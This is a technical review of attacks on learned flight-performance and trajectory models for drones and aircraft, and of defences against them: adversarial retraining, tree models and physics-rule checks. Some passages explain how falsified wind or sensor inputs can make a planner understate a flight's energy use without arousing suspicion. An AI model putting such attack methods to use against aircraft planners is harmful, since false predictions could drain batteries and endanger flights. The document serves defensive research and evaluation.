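# Security of learned flight-performance models for unmanned aircraft against false sensor, wind and weather inputs

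## What learned flight-performance models are and what an attack on their inputs means

A flight-performance model predicts an aircraft's performance under given conditions, including its power draw, energy use over a route, range, climb rate and landing distance. Its inputs describe the aircraft itself (airspeed, altitude, mass) and its operating conditions, which are the quantities outside the aircraft's control that affect performance, chiefly wind, air temperature and air pressure. Engineers have traditionally written such models as equations of flight or as tables. A learned model instead uses an input-output relation that developers fit to data, often a neural network. A well-known weakness of neural networks is that a small, carefully chosen change to the inputs can produce a large error in the output. This could matter a good deal for an unmanned aircraft, because its planning software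 may accept the prediction without a pilot checking it.

In a drone operation, a weather service, a station at the take-off site or the aircraft's own sensors supply wind, temperature and pressure. The planning software passes these to the flight-performance model with the route, speed and payload, compares the predicted energy with what the battery holds, and approves the flight, changes the route or keeps the aircraft on the ground. For example, *CVaR-based Flight Energy Risk Assessment for Multirotor UAVs* (Choudhry, Moon and colleagues, 2021) runs a deep energy model over simulated flights through a wind field to support a go/no-go decision before take-off.

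One false weather input can cause a large error in a drone's predicted energy use. Suppose a drone cruises at 15 m/s relative to the air, draws 400 watts and has 6 km to go. Against a 5 m/s headwind it covers ground at 10 m/s, so it needs 600 seconds and about 67 watt-hours (Wh). If someone falsely reports calm wind, the prediction falls to 400 seconds and 44 Wh, a third less energy. This calculation uses no neural network, so when a study finds a similar error in a learned model, the network is not necessarily the cause.

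### Why developers replace tables and equations

Developers usually choose a learned model for its speed. A learned model that imitates a slower reference simulation is called a surrogate. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) describe surrogates as routine in industry and add that developers are now preparing them for safety-critical uses.

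Memory is also a problem on board an aircraft. Ducoffe (2022), in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, lists memory, computing power and computing time as the obstacles to embedding already qualified models. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, sampled a heavy simulation code with six inputs and one output at 150,000 points and produced a network of 17,088 numbers, about a tenth of the size of the data set.

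Researchers turned to neural networks earlier for collision-avoidance software, which is not performance software but runs on similar hardware. Its decision logic is a large numeric table, and Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, attributes the interest in networks to the limited storage of certified avionics. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) still uses networks to fit such tables into the storage of current avionics, and adds a small lookup table for the inputs that the network gets wrong.

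In other cases, no good reference model exists. Mohaghegh's *DNN-Based Surrogate Modelling-Based Aircraft Performance* (2025) predicts the take-off and landing distances of Boeing 737s from a few basic inputs, without aerodynamic data, because early in a design engineers have mostly theory and sparse flight-test data to correct it. *Physics-Guided Adversarial Machine Learning for Aircraft Systems Simulation* (Ben Braiek, Reid and Khomh, 2022) argues, for crewed aircraft, that a network fitted to measurements requires less detailed knowledge of the system than a physics-based model does. Networks can also fit better. In *SmOOD* (2022), plain feedforward networks outperformed Gaussian processes, the mainstream statistical method for surrogates, on aircraft design quantities such as time to climb, where the simulated cases range from failed take-offs to rapid climbs.

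The case for learned models is stronger for small drones, because the physics is complicated and the research on it is recent. *A Comparative Study on Energy Consumption Models for Drones* (2022) lists wind, payload, ground speed, altitude and ambient temperature among the factors that affect energy use, says it is hard to include them all in a single model, and proposes a recurrent network. Choudhry and colleagues point out that analytical models often ignore crosswind and the interaction between rotors, and they cite an assessment in which existing energy models for drones disagreed by a factor of three to five.

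Data constrain a learned model only near the measured points, whereas equations constrain a model everywhere, including in conditions that nobody has flown. Ben Braiek and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees a learned model will behave correctly in operating conditions missing from its training set. An attacker can search for those conditions.

### Performance models and their relatives

Researchers have also attacked two other kinds of learned flight model, and much of the available evidence comes from them.

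A flight-dynamics model describes how the aircraft moves in response to its controls, and engineers use it to design or run a controller. *A Novel Flight Dynamics Modeling Using Robust Support Vector Regression* (Hashemi and Botez, 2023) presents one for a drone called the UAS-S4. The model takes altitude, speed and mass and returns the matrices A and B in the equation of motion dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where x is the state of the aircraft and u the control inputs. A trajectory predictor instead takes an aircraft's recent track and predicts its future positions.

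The consequences of an error depend on the type of model. False matrices in a dynamics model can make a controller unstable within seconds. A false trajectory shows the aircraft in the wrong place on a screen. A false energy prediction has no visible effect until near the end of the flight, when the battery runs out early. An attack on a dynamics model or a trajectory predictor is therefore decent evidence that false inputs can make a regression model fitted to flight data predict wrongly, but poor evidence of how many watt-hours an energy prediction would be off by.

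### Kinds of attack

The standard vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), which classifies attacks on predictive models first by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the adversary interferes with training by controlling some of the data, labels, parameters or code, for example by putting falsified flight logs in a manufacturer's training set. In an evasion attack, the adversary changes the inputs to a trained model, for example with a false wind report or a spoofed airspeed reading.

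Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box cases fall between the two. White-box access is a strong assumption for a proprietary flight planner, but NIST explains that analysts make it to test a system against the worst case. Secrecy also protects a model less than it might seem to, because an attacker can train a substitute model, work out false inputs against it, and try them on the real one.

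Any analysis of an attack on a model's inputs needs a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker can make to each input. For images, researchers usually keep ε small enough that a person would not notice the change. That test doesn't work for wind speeds, so the limit has to be set another way, such as by what a second sensor or a plausibility check would catch. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) allowed their attacker to change wind speeds by about 0.5 m/s, which is small compared with the ordinary error of many wind forecasts.

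### What counts as success when there are no classes

NIST words its definition of evasion for classifiers, where success is easy to recognise: the label flips from "stop sign" to something else. A flight-performance model returns a number. The regression form of an attack therefore asks for a false input x′ near the true input x that satisfies two conditions:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε  and  |f(x′) − f(x)| ≥ δ

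Here f is the model and δ is the smallest output error that counts. If no such x′ exists, the model is locally stable at x. (Ben Braiek and colleagues write the stability condition with the two Greek letters exchanged, an easy thing to trip over.)

Someone has to choose the threshold δ based on how the model is used, because the mathematics does not supply it. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) states that "There is no natural margin in regression tasks". Almost any change of input moves a continuous output a little, so without a threshold nearly every false reading would count as a successful attack. An error of 2 Wh is negligible for a drone that lands with 30 Wh left, but large for one that lands with 1 Wh left.

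Papers on regression attacks define a successful attack in different ways. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020), which studies image-based models, requires a minimum deviation in either direction. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019), which studies models that read brain signals, sets a one-sided target and searches for the smallest input change that pushes the output past it. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) looks for the largest output deviation that an input change within ε can cause, and notes that attacks on regression have no formal definition. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) had already called the problem "critical yet understudied" and proposed treating it as numerical instability, in which a small change in input changes the output too much.

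An evaluation can limit how much an attacker may change the inputs and measure the resulting damage, or it can set a level of damage and find the smallest change that causes it. The second approach is probably more useful to a flight planner because it gives an answer in physical units, such as how many metres per second of false wind it takes to use up the spare energy.

### The fast gradient sign method, with numbers

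The simplest recipe for finding x′ is the fast gradient sign method, which NIST credits to Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

L is the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is, and ∇L is its gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss grows for each input. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so it ignores the rate and moves every input by the full budget in the direction that makes the prediction worse.

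Suppose a planner uses the linear model

E = 190 + 6h − p

where E is the energy for a route in watt-hours, h the headwind in m/s and p the air pressure in kilopascals. The coefficients are invented for the example; the minus sign is there because rotors work harder in thin air. With h = 5 and p = 100 the model predicts 120 Wh. Say the flight really takes 118. With squared error as the loss, L = (120 − 118)² = 4, and the gradient is 2 × (120 − 118) × (6, −1) = (24, −4), whose signs are (+1, −1). Let ε be 1, meaning 1 m/s of wind and 1 kPa of pressure. The false inputs are then h′ = 6 and p′ = 99, and the prediction becomes 190 + 36 − 99 = 127 Wh.

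The output has moved by 7 Wh, which is ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, 6 + 1. For a linear model, no other input change within the budget moves the output further. With δ = 5 the attack succeeds, and with δ = 10 it fails. A real network is not linear, so the gradient is only reliable close to x. Stronger attacks such as projected gradient descent take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and clip the result to keep it within the budget.

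### Dangerous errors have a direction

The attack in the example is useless to anyone who wants to bring the drone down. The prediction was already 2 Wh too high and the method raised it further, so the operator now sets aside 127 Wh for a flight that needs 118 Wh. Reversing both signs, so that h′ = 4 and p′ = 101, lowers the prediction to 113 Wh, which is 5 Wh less than the flight will use. This second attack empties the battery, even though its squared error is smaller (25 versus 81).

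Underestimating the energy or landing distance a flight needs endangers it, while overestimating them only wastes capacity. For range and climb rate, overestimates are the dangerous error. Gauffriau and colleagues note that underestimating the resources a critical action consumes can create a deadly hazard that aviation authorities will not accept. In their aircraft application, an overestimate only means that the aircraft performs the action less often than it safely could. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* defines safety, for braking distance, as overestimating the reference model with high probability.

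Standard training doesn't account for any of this, because the usual squared-error loss penalizes errors in either direction equally. In Ducoffe's braking-distance case, a conventionally trained network was accurate on average, but its estimates were below the reference model's on about 55% of the test samples, even without an attack.

A competent attacker would consider the direction of the error. Heinrich and colleagues divide regression attacks into untargeted ones, which maximise the error; targeted ones, which steer the output towards a chosen value; and semi-targeted ones, which do as much damage as possible while keeping the output within chosen bounds. They note that an untargeted attack risks producing an absurd prediction that reveals the attack. Against a drone planner, the natural choice would be a semi-targeted attack that makes the predicted energy use too low, but not low enough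 to arouse suspicion. An adversary who only wants deliveries grounded could make the prediction too high instead.

### The nearest published case

Nobody appears to have published an attack on a learned drone energy or range predictor that takes weather inputs. *DPAD* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) may come close, because it presents attacks on models for drone "trajectory and state prediction", a phrase broad enough to cover energy.

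The closest clear analogue is an attack on wind-power forecasting. Heinrich and colleagues falsified the wind-speed inputs of two kinds of neural network. A recurrent network forecast the output of individual wind farms from a short series of predicted wind speeds and the farm's recent output. A convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, forecast output for the whole of Germany from weather maps. The attacks were white-box and used 100 steps of projected gradient descent. Heinrich and colleagues also calculated from physics that a 0.5 m/s error in wind speed should never change output by more than 10% of rated power, even on the steepest part of a reference turbine's power curve.

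The wind-farm network stayed well inside that, with its average error rising from 12.9% of installed capacity to 15.3%. The Germany network's error rose from 5.2% to 46.2%. Random noise of the same size left it at 5.2%, even in the worst of 100 draws, so an ordinary test with noisy inputs would have missed the problem. In the example shown, forcing the wind-farm network to follow a forecast chosen by the attacker took a budget twenty times larger, or roughly 10 m/s. The false wind series then often had the same shape as the false power forecast, as it should if the model has the physics about right.

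One possible reason for the gap is the number of inputs. In the linear example, the damage was ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, which can grow with the number of inputs. The wind-farm network took eight values, while the network that used maps took five hourly maps of 100 × 85 wind speeds. An attacker could therefore nudge 42,500 values up or down, in patterns that real weather would never produce. The two networks also differed in architecture and data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of input count. But if this explanation is right, an attacker has very little scope to mislead a drone energy model that takes a single wind speed and a single air density, and much more if the model takes a gridded wind field.

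## The view that the model itself is the weak point and should be retrained on attacks

The most direct response to false inputs that mislead a model is to treat the model as the weak point and retrain it. In adversarial retraining, developers attack their own model, collect the false inputs that worked, pair each one with the correct output, add these pairs to the training data, and retrain. Seyed Mohammad Hashemi, Ruxandra Botez and their colleagues at the École de technologie supérieure (ETS) in Montreal have made the fullest case for this in aviation. They attacked and retrained trajectory predictors and a flight-dynamics model of a drone, but not a model of energy or range.

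A practical advantage of retraining is that a drone manufacturer can do it alone, without adding hardware to the aircraft. The manufacturer controls how it trains its model, but not the weather service, the radio link or the customer's sensors.

### Six trajectory predictors

*Novel Trajectory Prediction and Flight Dynamics Modelling and Control* (Hashemi, 2022) includes a study that Hashemi first published in 2020 with Botez and Lucian Teodor Grigorie. The study uses US Federal Aviation Administration data on 1,676 flights by fixed-wing aircraft on one route. Its models take latitude, longitude, altitude, speed and time as inputs and predict the next latitude, longitude, altitude and time.

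The study compares six types of model. Two are older statistical methods, logistic regression and support vector regression. The other four are neural networks: a plain deep network, a convolutional network, a recurrent network, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is a recurrent network with a mechanism for keeping or discarding earlier inputs.

The attack searches for a small input change ε that moves the output by at least δ. The search started from ε = 0.01 and δ = 100 and ended at different values for each model, with ε between about 0.010 and 0.024. For all six models, the fooling rate was 100%, meaning every attacked input moved the output by at least δ.

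Two further results strengthen the case. False inputs made for one model usually worked on the others too, with transfer rates of roughly 78% to 98%. That makes an attack through a substitute model plausible. (All six models shared the same training data, which makes transfer easier than it would be for an outsider.)

Hashemi also compared attacks with random noise, using a "local intrinsic dimensionality" score computed from the distances between each input and its nearest neighbours in the data. Attacked inputs scored higher than the originals, while inputs with random noise scored about the same as the originals. A simple classifier using this score distinguished attacked inputs from the rest with 84% to 88% accuracy on test data. So, as with the wind-power forecasts, testing a model on noisy inputs cannot replace testing it on attacks.

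However, using such a classifier as an alarm would cause frequent false alarms. If it were equally accurate on genuine and false inputs, an accuracy of 86% would mean rejecting about 140 of every 1,000 genuine inputs.

### What retraining did for the predictors

Hashemi then retrained all six models on a mixture of original and attacked inputs. The usual form of the loss is

J_total = c · J(x) + (1 − c) · J(x′)

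where J(x) is the error on the original input, J(x′) the error on the attacked one, and c a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. The table gives the results for c = 0.5.

| Model | ε | δ | Fooling rate before | Fooling rate after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0103 | 59 | 100% | 83% | 65% |
| Support vector regression | 0.0174 | 126 | 100% | 76% | 57% |
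| Plain deep network | 0.0139 | 207 | 100% | 79% | 64% |
| Convolutional network | 0.0165 | 67 | 100% | 82% | 58% |
| Recurrent network | 0.0237 | 106 | 100% | 80% | 58% |
| LSTM | 0.0142 | 92 | 100% | 74% | 61% |

These are weak results for a defence, since roughly four attacks in five still succeed. Hashemi reports that retraining increased the models' error rates but gives no accuracy figure from before retraining, so the size of the increase is unknown. The study also does not define how close a prediction must be to count as accurate.

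The balance c is supposed to let a developer trade accuracy for robustness. Hashemi also tried 0.25 and 0.75, but changing c made almost no difference on average. Over the six models, the fooling rate was 80% at c = 0.25 and 79% at both higher values, while the average accuracy stayed between 60% and 61%. Individual models responded differently. As c rose from 0.25 to 0.75, the LSTM's fooling rate fell from 79% to 73% and its accuracy from 61.5% to 59.5%. Support vector regression also became slightly harder to fool and less accurate, the convolutional network did the reverse, and logistic regression improved on both counts.

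The study's results don't support its further conclusion that the conventional models resisted attack better than the deep networks. Before retraining, every model failed every time, and afterwards logistic regression, a conventional model, had the highest fooling rate at all three values of c.

### The UAS-S4 flight-dynamics model

The drone study by Hashemi and Botez makes a much better case. Its aircraft, the UAS-S4, is a fixed-wing drone with a 4.2 m wingspan and a maximum take-off weight of 80 kg. The ETS laboratory already had 216 local models of how the drone moves, one for each combination of nine altitudes, six masses and four speeds. Each is a pair of matrices, A and B, that is accurate near its own flight condition and less accurate further from it.

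In the older method, which Hashemi and Botez call local linear scheduling, the controller uses whichever local model covers the current condition. Each model covers a block of conditions, but its matrices describe only one of them. The method works worst near the edge of a block, where the aircraft is furthest from that condition. A regression model can instead predict matrices for any condition between those the local models describe.

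216 examples are few for training, so Hashemi and Botez generated more. For a local model Z, they found its three nearest neighbours and calculated their average C. They then made new examples by moving from Z towards C or away from it:

Z′ = Z + λ(C − Z)  or  Z′ = Z + λ(Z − C)

This brought the total to 3,642, of which about 94% are synthetic.

They trained a support vector regression on these to predict the two matrices from altitude, speed and mass. Support vector regression looks for the flattest function that keeps its predictions within a set band around the training values. A mathematical device called a kernel lets that function be curved. The eigenvalues are the numbers that determine whether the aircraft's motion dies away or grows, and their average error never exceeded 2.38% on five flight conditions kept out of training.

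Hashemi and Botez next attacked the model with an adapted version of the fast gradient sign method. The original method needs a class label, which they replaced with an output value outside a permitted band around the correct one. They followed the gradient back to the inputs, changed them, and checked whether the new prediction had left the band. If it had, they added the false input to the retraining set as an adversarial example. They retrained with c = 0.5, which they describe as a fair middle value and did not try to optimise.

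To see what the errors do in flight, they put each model behind the same standard controller, a linear quadratic regulator, and simulated a sudden command to change the pitch angle. The rise time, which is how long the aircraft takes to get most of the way to the new angle, was:

- 4.87 seconds with the plain learned model, which failed under attack
- 5.29 seconds with the retrained model, which passed
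- 5.63 seconds with the older scheduled model, which also passed

Over 120 flight conditions near the edges of the blocks, the plain model shortened the pitch rise time by an average of 13.5% compared with the scheduled model, and the retrained model shortened it by an average of 6.1%. Roll and yaw followed the same pattern.

### What the trade buys

The learned model gained 0.76 seconds over the old method, and the retrained version kept 0.34 seconds of that gain. Retraining therefore lost a little more than half of the benefit of using a learned model, and the averages over 120 conditions give nearly the same proportion. The best argument in the ETS work is that the retrained model still responds faster than the old method and survives an attack that defeats the plain model.

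However, the exact loss of accuracy from retraining is uncertain. Hashemi and Botez describe the retrained model's response as recorded under attack, while the plain model's 4.87 seconds can only come from a run without an attack. The 0.42-second difference may therefore include both accuracy lost in retraining and remaining damage from the attack.

The old method passed the pitch test. Near the test condition, it uses one pair of matrices for every speed from 41.8 to 43 m/s, every altitude from 5,625 to 6,000 m and every mass from 53 to 55 kg, so a false reading within those limits changes nothing. Someone concerned only with this attack could keep the old model, so the argument for retraining depends on wanting the extra performance.

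Hashemi and Botez's study has limited relevance to a drone's energy planner. The model's inputs are altitude, speed and mass. Altitude partly stands in for air density, but wind and temperature are not inputs, so the study doesn't test false weather. They also report only whether the defence passed or failed, not how far the attacked predictions were from the correct ones. An energy planner would need to know the size of that error to decide how much battery to hold back.

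### How large were the attacks?

Neither ETS study gives the size of its attacks in physical units. For the trajectory predictors, the attack size ε is about 0.01 to 0.024. An ε of 0.01 would be about 1.1 km if the unit is a degree of latitude, but about 3 mm if it is a foot of altitude. If the inputs were scaled to run from 0 to 1 before the attack, it would be 1% of the range in the data, perhaps 400 feet of altitude for an airliner.

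The threshold δ has the same problem. It ranges from 59 to 207 and applies to an output that combines latitude, longitude, altitude and time. Those values are implausibly large for errors in degrees, so altitude or time presumably dominates. If altitude is in feet, an error of 100 is a tenth of the usual vertical separation between airliners, but if it is in hundreds of feet, as it often is in air traffic systems, the same error is 10,000 feet. Whether a 100% fooling rate is alarming depends a lot on which unit the data use.

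Counting any large change in the output as a success has another problem. An aircraft's next position is roughly its current position plus its speed times the elapsed time. If someone falsifies the current position by 1 km, even a perfect predictor will be wrong by about 1 km. The fooling rate does not separate this unavoidable error from any extra error the network adds, and that shared error may partly explain why false inputs transferred so well between such different models.

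The drone study's list of symbols defines ε as a perturbation to the model's output, which the attack then traces back to the inputs. Hashemi and Botez do not report the resulting change in metres, metres per second or kilograms, but their other results allow a rough check.

At the edge of a block, the old scheduled method is in effect a controller working from false readings. In one example, the aircraft flies at 41.8 m/s and 5,625 m with a mass of 55 kg, while the controller uses matrices for 43 m/s, 6,000 m and 53 kg. No entry in those matrices differs by more than 14% from the learned model's prediction for the true condition. The controller still works, but it responds 0.76 seconds more slowly.

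So an input error of 375 m, 1.2 m/s and 2 kg is harmless when the matrices change with flight condition as they should. An attack that makes the controller fail must either have changed the inputs by much more than that, which a second sensor would easily catch, or have found inputs for which the fitted model behaves nothing like the aircraft. That mismatch would be a defect of the learned model that retraining ought to fix. The published results don't distinguish between these two explanations.

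### Why retraining costs accuracy

Researchers developed adversarial retraining for image classifiers, where they can safely assume that an attack does not change the correct output. If an attacker changes the pixels of a stop sign image too slightly for a person to notice, the image still shows a stop sign, so training the network on the altered image with the original label teaches it the correct answer.

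Wind is different because the same reported value can be false on one day and true on another. In the linear planner from the earlier example, E = 190 + 6h − p, each extra metre per second of headwind h adds 6 Wh. If the real headwind is 5 m/s and an attacker reports 4 m/s, retraining would pair the false 4 m/s with the energy needed at 5 m/s. On a day when the headwind is 4 m/s, the correct energy is 6 Wh lower. The model receives the same input in both cases, so it can't predict both energies.

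Retraining can make this model less sensitive to a false wind only by making it less sensitive to wind in general. Suppose it cut the wind coefficient from 6 to 3 Wh per m/s and left the prediction right for average conditions. A wind reading falsified by 1 m/s would then shift the prediction by 3 Wh instead of 6. But when the headwind really was 10 m/s stronger than average, the planner would underestimate the energy needed by 30 Wh, even without an attacker, and the aircraft could run out of charge.

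The conflict is less severe when the inputs contain some of the same information. If a model also receives airspeed and ground speed, the difference between them gives an independent estimate of the wind along the track. Retraining could make the model give less weight to a reported wind that disagrees with that estimate. The conflict is also less severe for attacks that exploit a flaw in the fit, such as a sharp bump between two training points, because removing the bump makes the model both more robust and more accurate.

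Retraining can therefore help most where a model responds to input changes that should not matter. Ben Braiek and colleagues use a version of this idea, retraining a model on inputs for which it breaks known physical rules.

### Trees, generative networks and a blockchain

Two other studies compare retraining with alternatives. One is a 2022 study from Amsterdam, *The attack and defense on aircraft trajectory prediction algorithms*, in which Van Iersel, Murrieta-Mendoza and colleagues predicted an aircraft's future heading with a deep neural network, a random forest and extreme gradient boosting. The last two methods combine many decision trees, each of which sorts an input through yes-or-no questions such as "is the speed above 200 knots?". Gradient boosting was the most robust of the three. Retraining appeared to help against weak attacks, but the study concludes only that it "may benefit"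 the models. Hashemi and Botez co-wrote the study, so it does not independently confirm the ETS results.

A tree-based method did well, but a tree model's robustness score means little unless the attack was suited to trees. A decision tree's output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Where it is flat, the gradient is zero and gives an attacker no direction in which to change the inputs. An attacker can get around this by making false inputs against a neural network and trying them on the trees, or by searching directly for the nearest jump.

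Hashemi, Botez and Ghazi (2024), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction Using Random Forest Methodology Application to UAS-S4 Ehécatl*, later applied random forests to simulated tracks of the same drone. The study's own robustness result concerns overfitting, which is when a model fits its training data too closely to work well on new data. For resistance to attacks, the study cites earlier research.

The most elaborate proposal is *Aircraft Trajectory Prediction Enhanced through Resilient Generative Adversarial Networks Secured by Blockchain* (Hashemi, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023). A generative adversarial network is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces artificial data, here flight tracks, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The idea is to train the predictor alongside such a pair to expose it to false tracks throughout its training.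 The data were 1,820 tracks from a UAS-S4 simulator, which ran on the learned flight-dynamics model from the drone study.

Against a white-box attack, the generative network did no better than an ordinary LSTM. After five iterations of the gradient attack, the fooling rate was 61.3% for the generative network and 59.9% for the LSTM. The LSTM's rate is well below the 100% in the 2020 study, which used the same adapted gradient method, so a fooling rate is not a fixed property of a type of model. The data differ between the two studies, and the thresholds may too.

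The defended versions have far lower fooling rates, at 9.8% for a retrained LSTM, 4.8% for the generative network and 2.8% for the generative network with a blockchain, but these figures are for black-box attacks, and there is no black-box figure for an undefended model to compare them with. The black-box rates also fall as iterations increase, from 25.4% to 9.8% for the retrained LSTM, while the white-box rates rise. More steps should not make an attack weaker, so "iterations" may mean something different in the two tests.

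Hashemi and colleagues conclude that the blockchain version can outperform the others against both white-box and black-box attacks, but they report no white-box result for it.

The blockchain's contribution is also easy to overrate. It stores accepted predictions in linked blocks so that nobody can quietly alter them later, but this doesn't verify the wind readings behind them. Before adding a new prediction, the system compares it with the stored ones and rejects it if the difference exceeds a threshold. The comparison, not the blockchain, stops a false prediction, and it would work just as well with an ordinary database.

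### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Hashemi and Botez used the adapted gradient attack both to make the retraining data and to test the retrained model. They report no other kind of attack, and do not report making new false inputs against the retrained model. This is the most serious gap in their evidence, because resisting the attack used in training is the minimum to expect of a defence.

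In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Using attacks tailored to each defence, they broke six completely and one partly. One of the defences they broke was a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, the same score that separated attacked from noisy inputs in the ETS trajectory study. The detector had seemed effective against attackers who did not try to evade it.

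The same work gives some support to the ETS position, because the two defences that held up both used adversarial training. In the better known of them, the developers attack the network with many small gradient steps at every stage of training, so the false inputs are updated as the model changes. Retraining once on a fixed collection of false inputs is a much weaker procedure. Training on one-step attacks can distort the network's gradients near the training points. A one-step attack then goes in the wrong direction and fails, while an attack with many steps still succeeds.

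Attacks on regression models are also no longer limited to a single step. Yu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, use optimisation to spread a perturbation over several frames of a road vehicle's track. The equivalent for a drone would be a series of slightly false wind reports, none suspicious by itself.

The UAS-S4 model has only three inputs, so a proper test would take little compute and wouldn't need a sophisticated attack. An evaluator could divide the permitted error in altitude, speed and mass into 50 steps each, run the retrained model on all 125,000 combinations, and record the worst result. Because this search doesn't use gradients, distorted gradients couldn't mask failures. The evaluator could also report practical limits, such as the smallest altitude error that makes the controller unstable. The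 grid could miss a narrow spike between its points, but its results would still be far more informative than a pass.

A model that takes a whole wind map has too many inputs for this, but retraining has shown the clearest benefit on such models. Heinrich and colleagues retrained their wind-power networks using a multi-step attack, and the robustness score of the network for Germany rose from below 0.1 to above 0.46 on a scale of 0 to 1. Retraining can make a network of that kind stop responding to patterns that no real weather produces while it still responds to the wind. A single wind reading contains no such patterns, so a planner that uses only one reading can't benefit from retraining in this way.

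## The view that the model should be made to obey known physics

Adversarial retraining teaches a network to give the same answer after its inputs change, but the answer should change when the input is a wind speed that affects energy use. Ben Braiek and colleagues, from Polytechnique Montréal and the aircraft maker Bombardier, want the prediction to change with the input, but only in the direction that physics requires. They worry about any plausible flight condition at which the network contradicts physics, whether an attacker chose that condition or the aircraft flew into it.

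Their work deals with the design and certification of crewed jets, not security. US certification rules require aircraft equipment to work under all foreseeable operating conditions. Flight tests cover only some of these conditions, so engineers need a model that gives reasonable predictions for the rest.

The team studied two performance models. One predicts the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, from airspeed, weight and the positions of the slats and flaps (movable surfaces that add lift at low speed). The other predicts the temperature of the wing's leading edge at two sensors while hot air inside the wing keeps ice off. Its inputs include altitude, airspeed, outside air temperature, and the pressure and temperature of the hot air.

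### How the method works

The engineers first write sensitivity rules, which state whether the output must rise or fall when certain inputs change. A slower aircraft has to deflect the air more steeply to hold up the same weight, and a heavier one needs more lift at the same speed. Lower airspeed or higher weight must therefore raise the angle of attack, and so must retracting the slats or flaps. Another rule requires the opposite changes to lower it. The engineers also add an invariance rule, which requires very small input changes to leave the output almost unchanged.

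Each rule, applied to a recorded flight condition x, defines a region to search. For the airspeed and weight rule, the region contains every condition with a lower airspeed and a higher weight than x. The other inputs stay fixed, apart from a small allowance for sensor noise. The software then discards conditions outside the flight envelope, such as an airspeed the aircraft can't reach at that altitude or one too fast for extended flaps. Only 31% of the conditions drawn at random for the angle-of-attack model were inside the envelope.

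For each remaining condition x̂, a deviation function measures how far the network f moved the wrong way:

- f(x) − f(x̂) if the output should rise
- f(x̂) − f(x) if it should fall
- |f(x) − f(x̂)| if it should stay the same

A deviation counts as a violation if it exceeds a tolerance, which experts set to allow for noise in the flight-test sensors. An early version of the method had no tolerance and reported many violations that were only tiny movements in the wrong direction.

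The team mainly used particle swarm optimisation to find violations. A population of candidate conditions moves through the region in steps. Each candidate keeps some of its previous motion and also moves towards the largest deviation it has found and the largest that any candidate has found. The search needs only the network's outputs, so an outsider could run it as a black-box attack. The team compared it with random sampling and a genetic algorithm, which combines pairs of promising candidates and randomly alters their offspring.

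The last step is to retrain the network with a penalty for the violations. For a rule about direction, the loss becomes

prediction error + λ · (max(tol, dev) − tol)²

where dev is the deviation, tol the tolerance, and λ a weight that the software recalculates during training to keep the two terms at a similar size. (The printed pseudocode multiplies λ by the prediction error instead of the penalty. That must be a slip, since a network trained that way would never learn the rules.)

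To illustrate one rule with invented numbers, suppose the network predicts an angle of attack of 5.0° at 200 knots and 40 tonnes, and the search moves to 190 knots and 41 tonnes. Lift is roughly proportional to the angle times the square of the airspeed, so the angle should rise by a factor of (200/190)² × 41/40, or about 1.14, to 5.7°. The network predicts 4.4° instead. The deviation is the drop from the first prediction, 5.0 − 4.4 = 0.6°, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.2°, so the penalty is (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16. A prediction of 4.9° would have been within the tolerance and incurred no penalty.

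A prediction of 5.0° would also incur no penalty, even though the correct answer is 5.7°, because the rule penalizes only changes in the wrong direction. A network that predicted the same angle for every flight would satisfy all the rules, and only the ordinary prediction error in the loss discourages that.

### What the search found

The angle-of-attack data contained 1,338 steady flight conditions. The anti-icing data contained only 90, because a pilot may have to fly steadily for tens of minutes to produce one point. The team split each data set into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. The table gives the violations found around the training flights in 903,000 trials, and the effect of retraining, measured on the test flights. Errors are root-mean-square values, and the anti-icing model has a separate error for each temperature sensor.

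| Model | Search | Violations found | Violations removed by retraining | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Random | 3,186 | 81% | 0.498° | 0.497° |
| Angle of attack | Swarm | 25,134 | 85% | 0.498° | 0.996° |
| Angle of attack | Genetic | 2,161 | 78% | 0.498° | 0.444° |
| Anti-icing | Random | 67 | 100% | 4.1 and 7.5 °C | 4.7 and 7.9 °C |
| Anti-icing | Swarm | 3,885 | 99.9% | 4.1 and 7.5 °C | 4.4 and 6.8 °C |
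| Anti-icing | Genetic | 56 | 99.1% | 4.1 and 7.5 °C | 4.0 and 7.2 °C |

The swarm found about eight times as many violations as random sampling in the angle-of-attack model and nearly sixty times as many in the anti-icing model. A developer who tested the anti-icing model only by random sampling would have seen 67 violations in 903,000 trials and might well have approved it.

The swarm's totals don't show how much of the flight envelope has violations, though, because the swarm is designed to concentrate where it has already found them. Random sampling gives a fairer estimate. Roughly 1% of the random draws that fell inside the envelope broke a rule of the angle-of-attack model.

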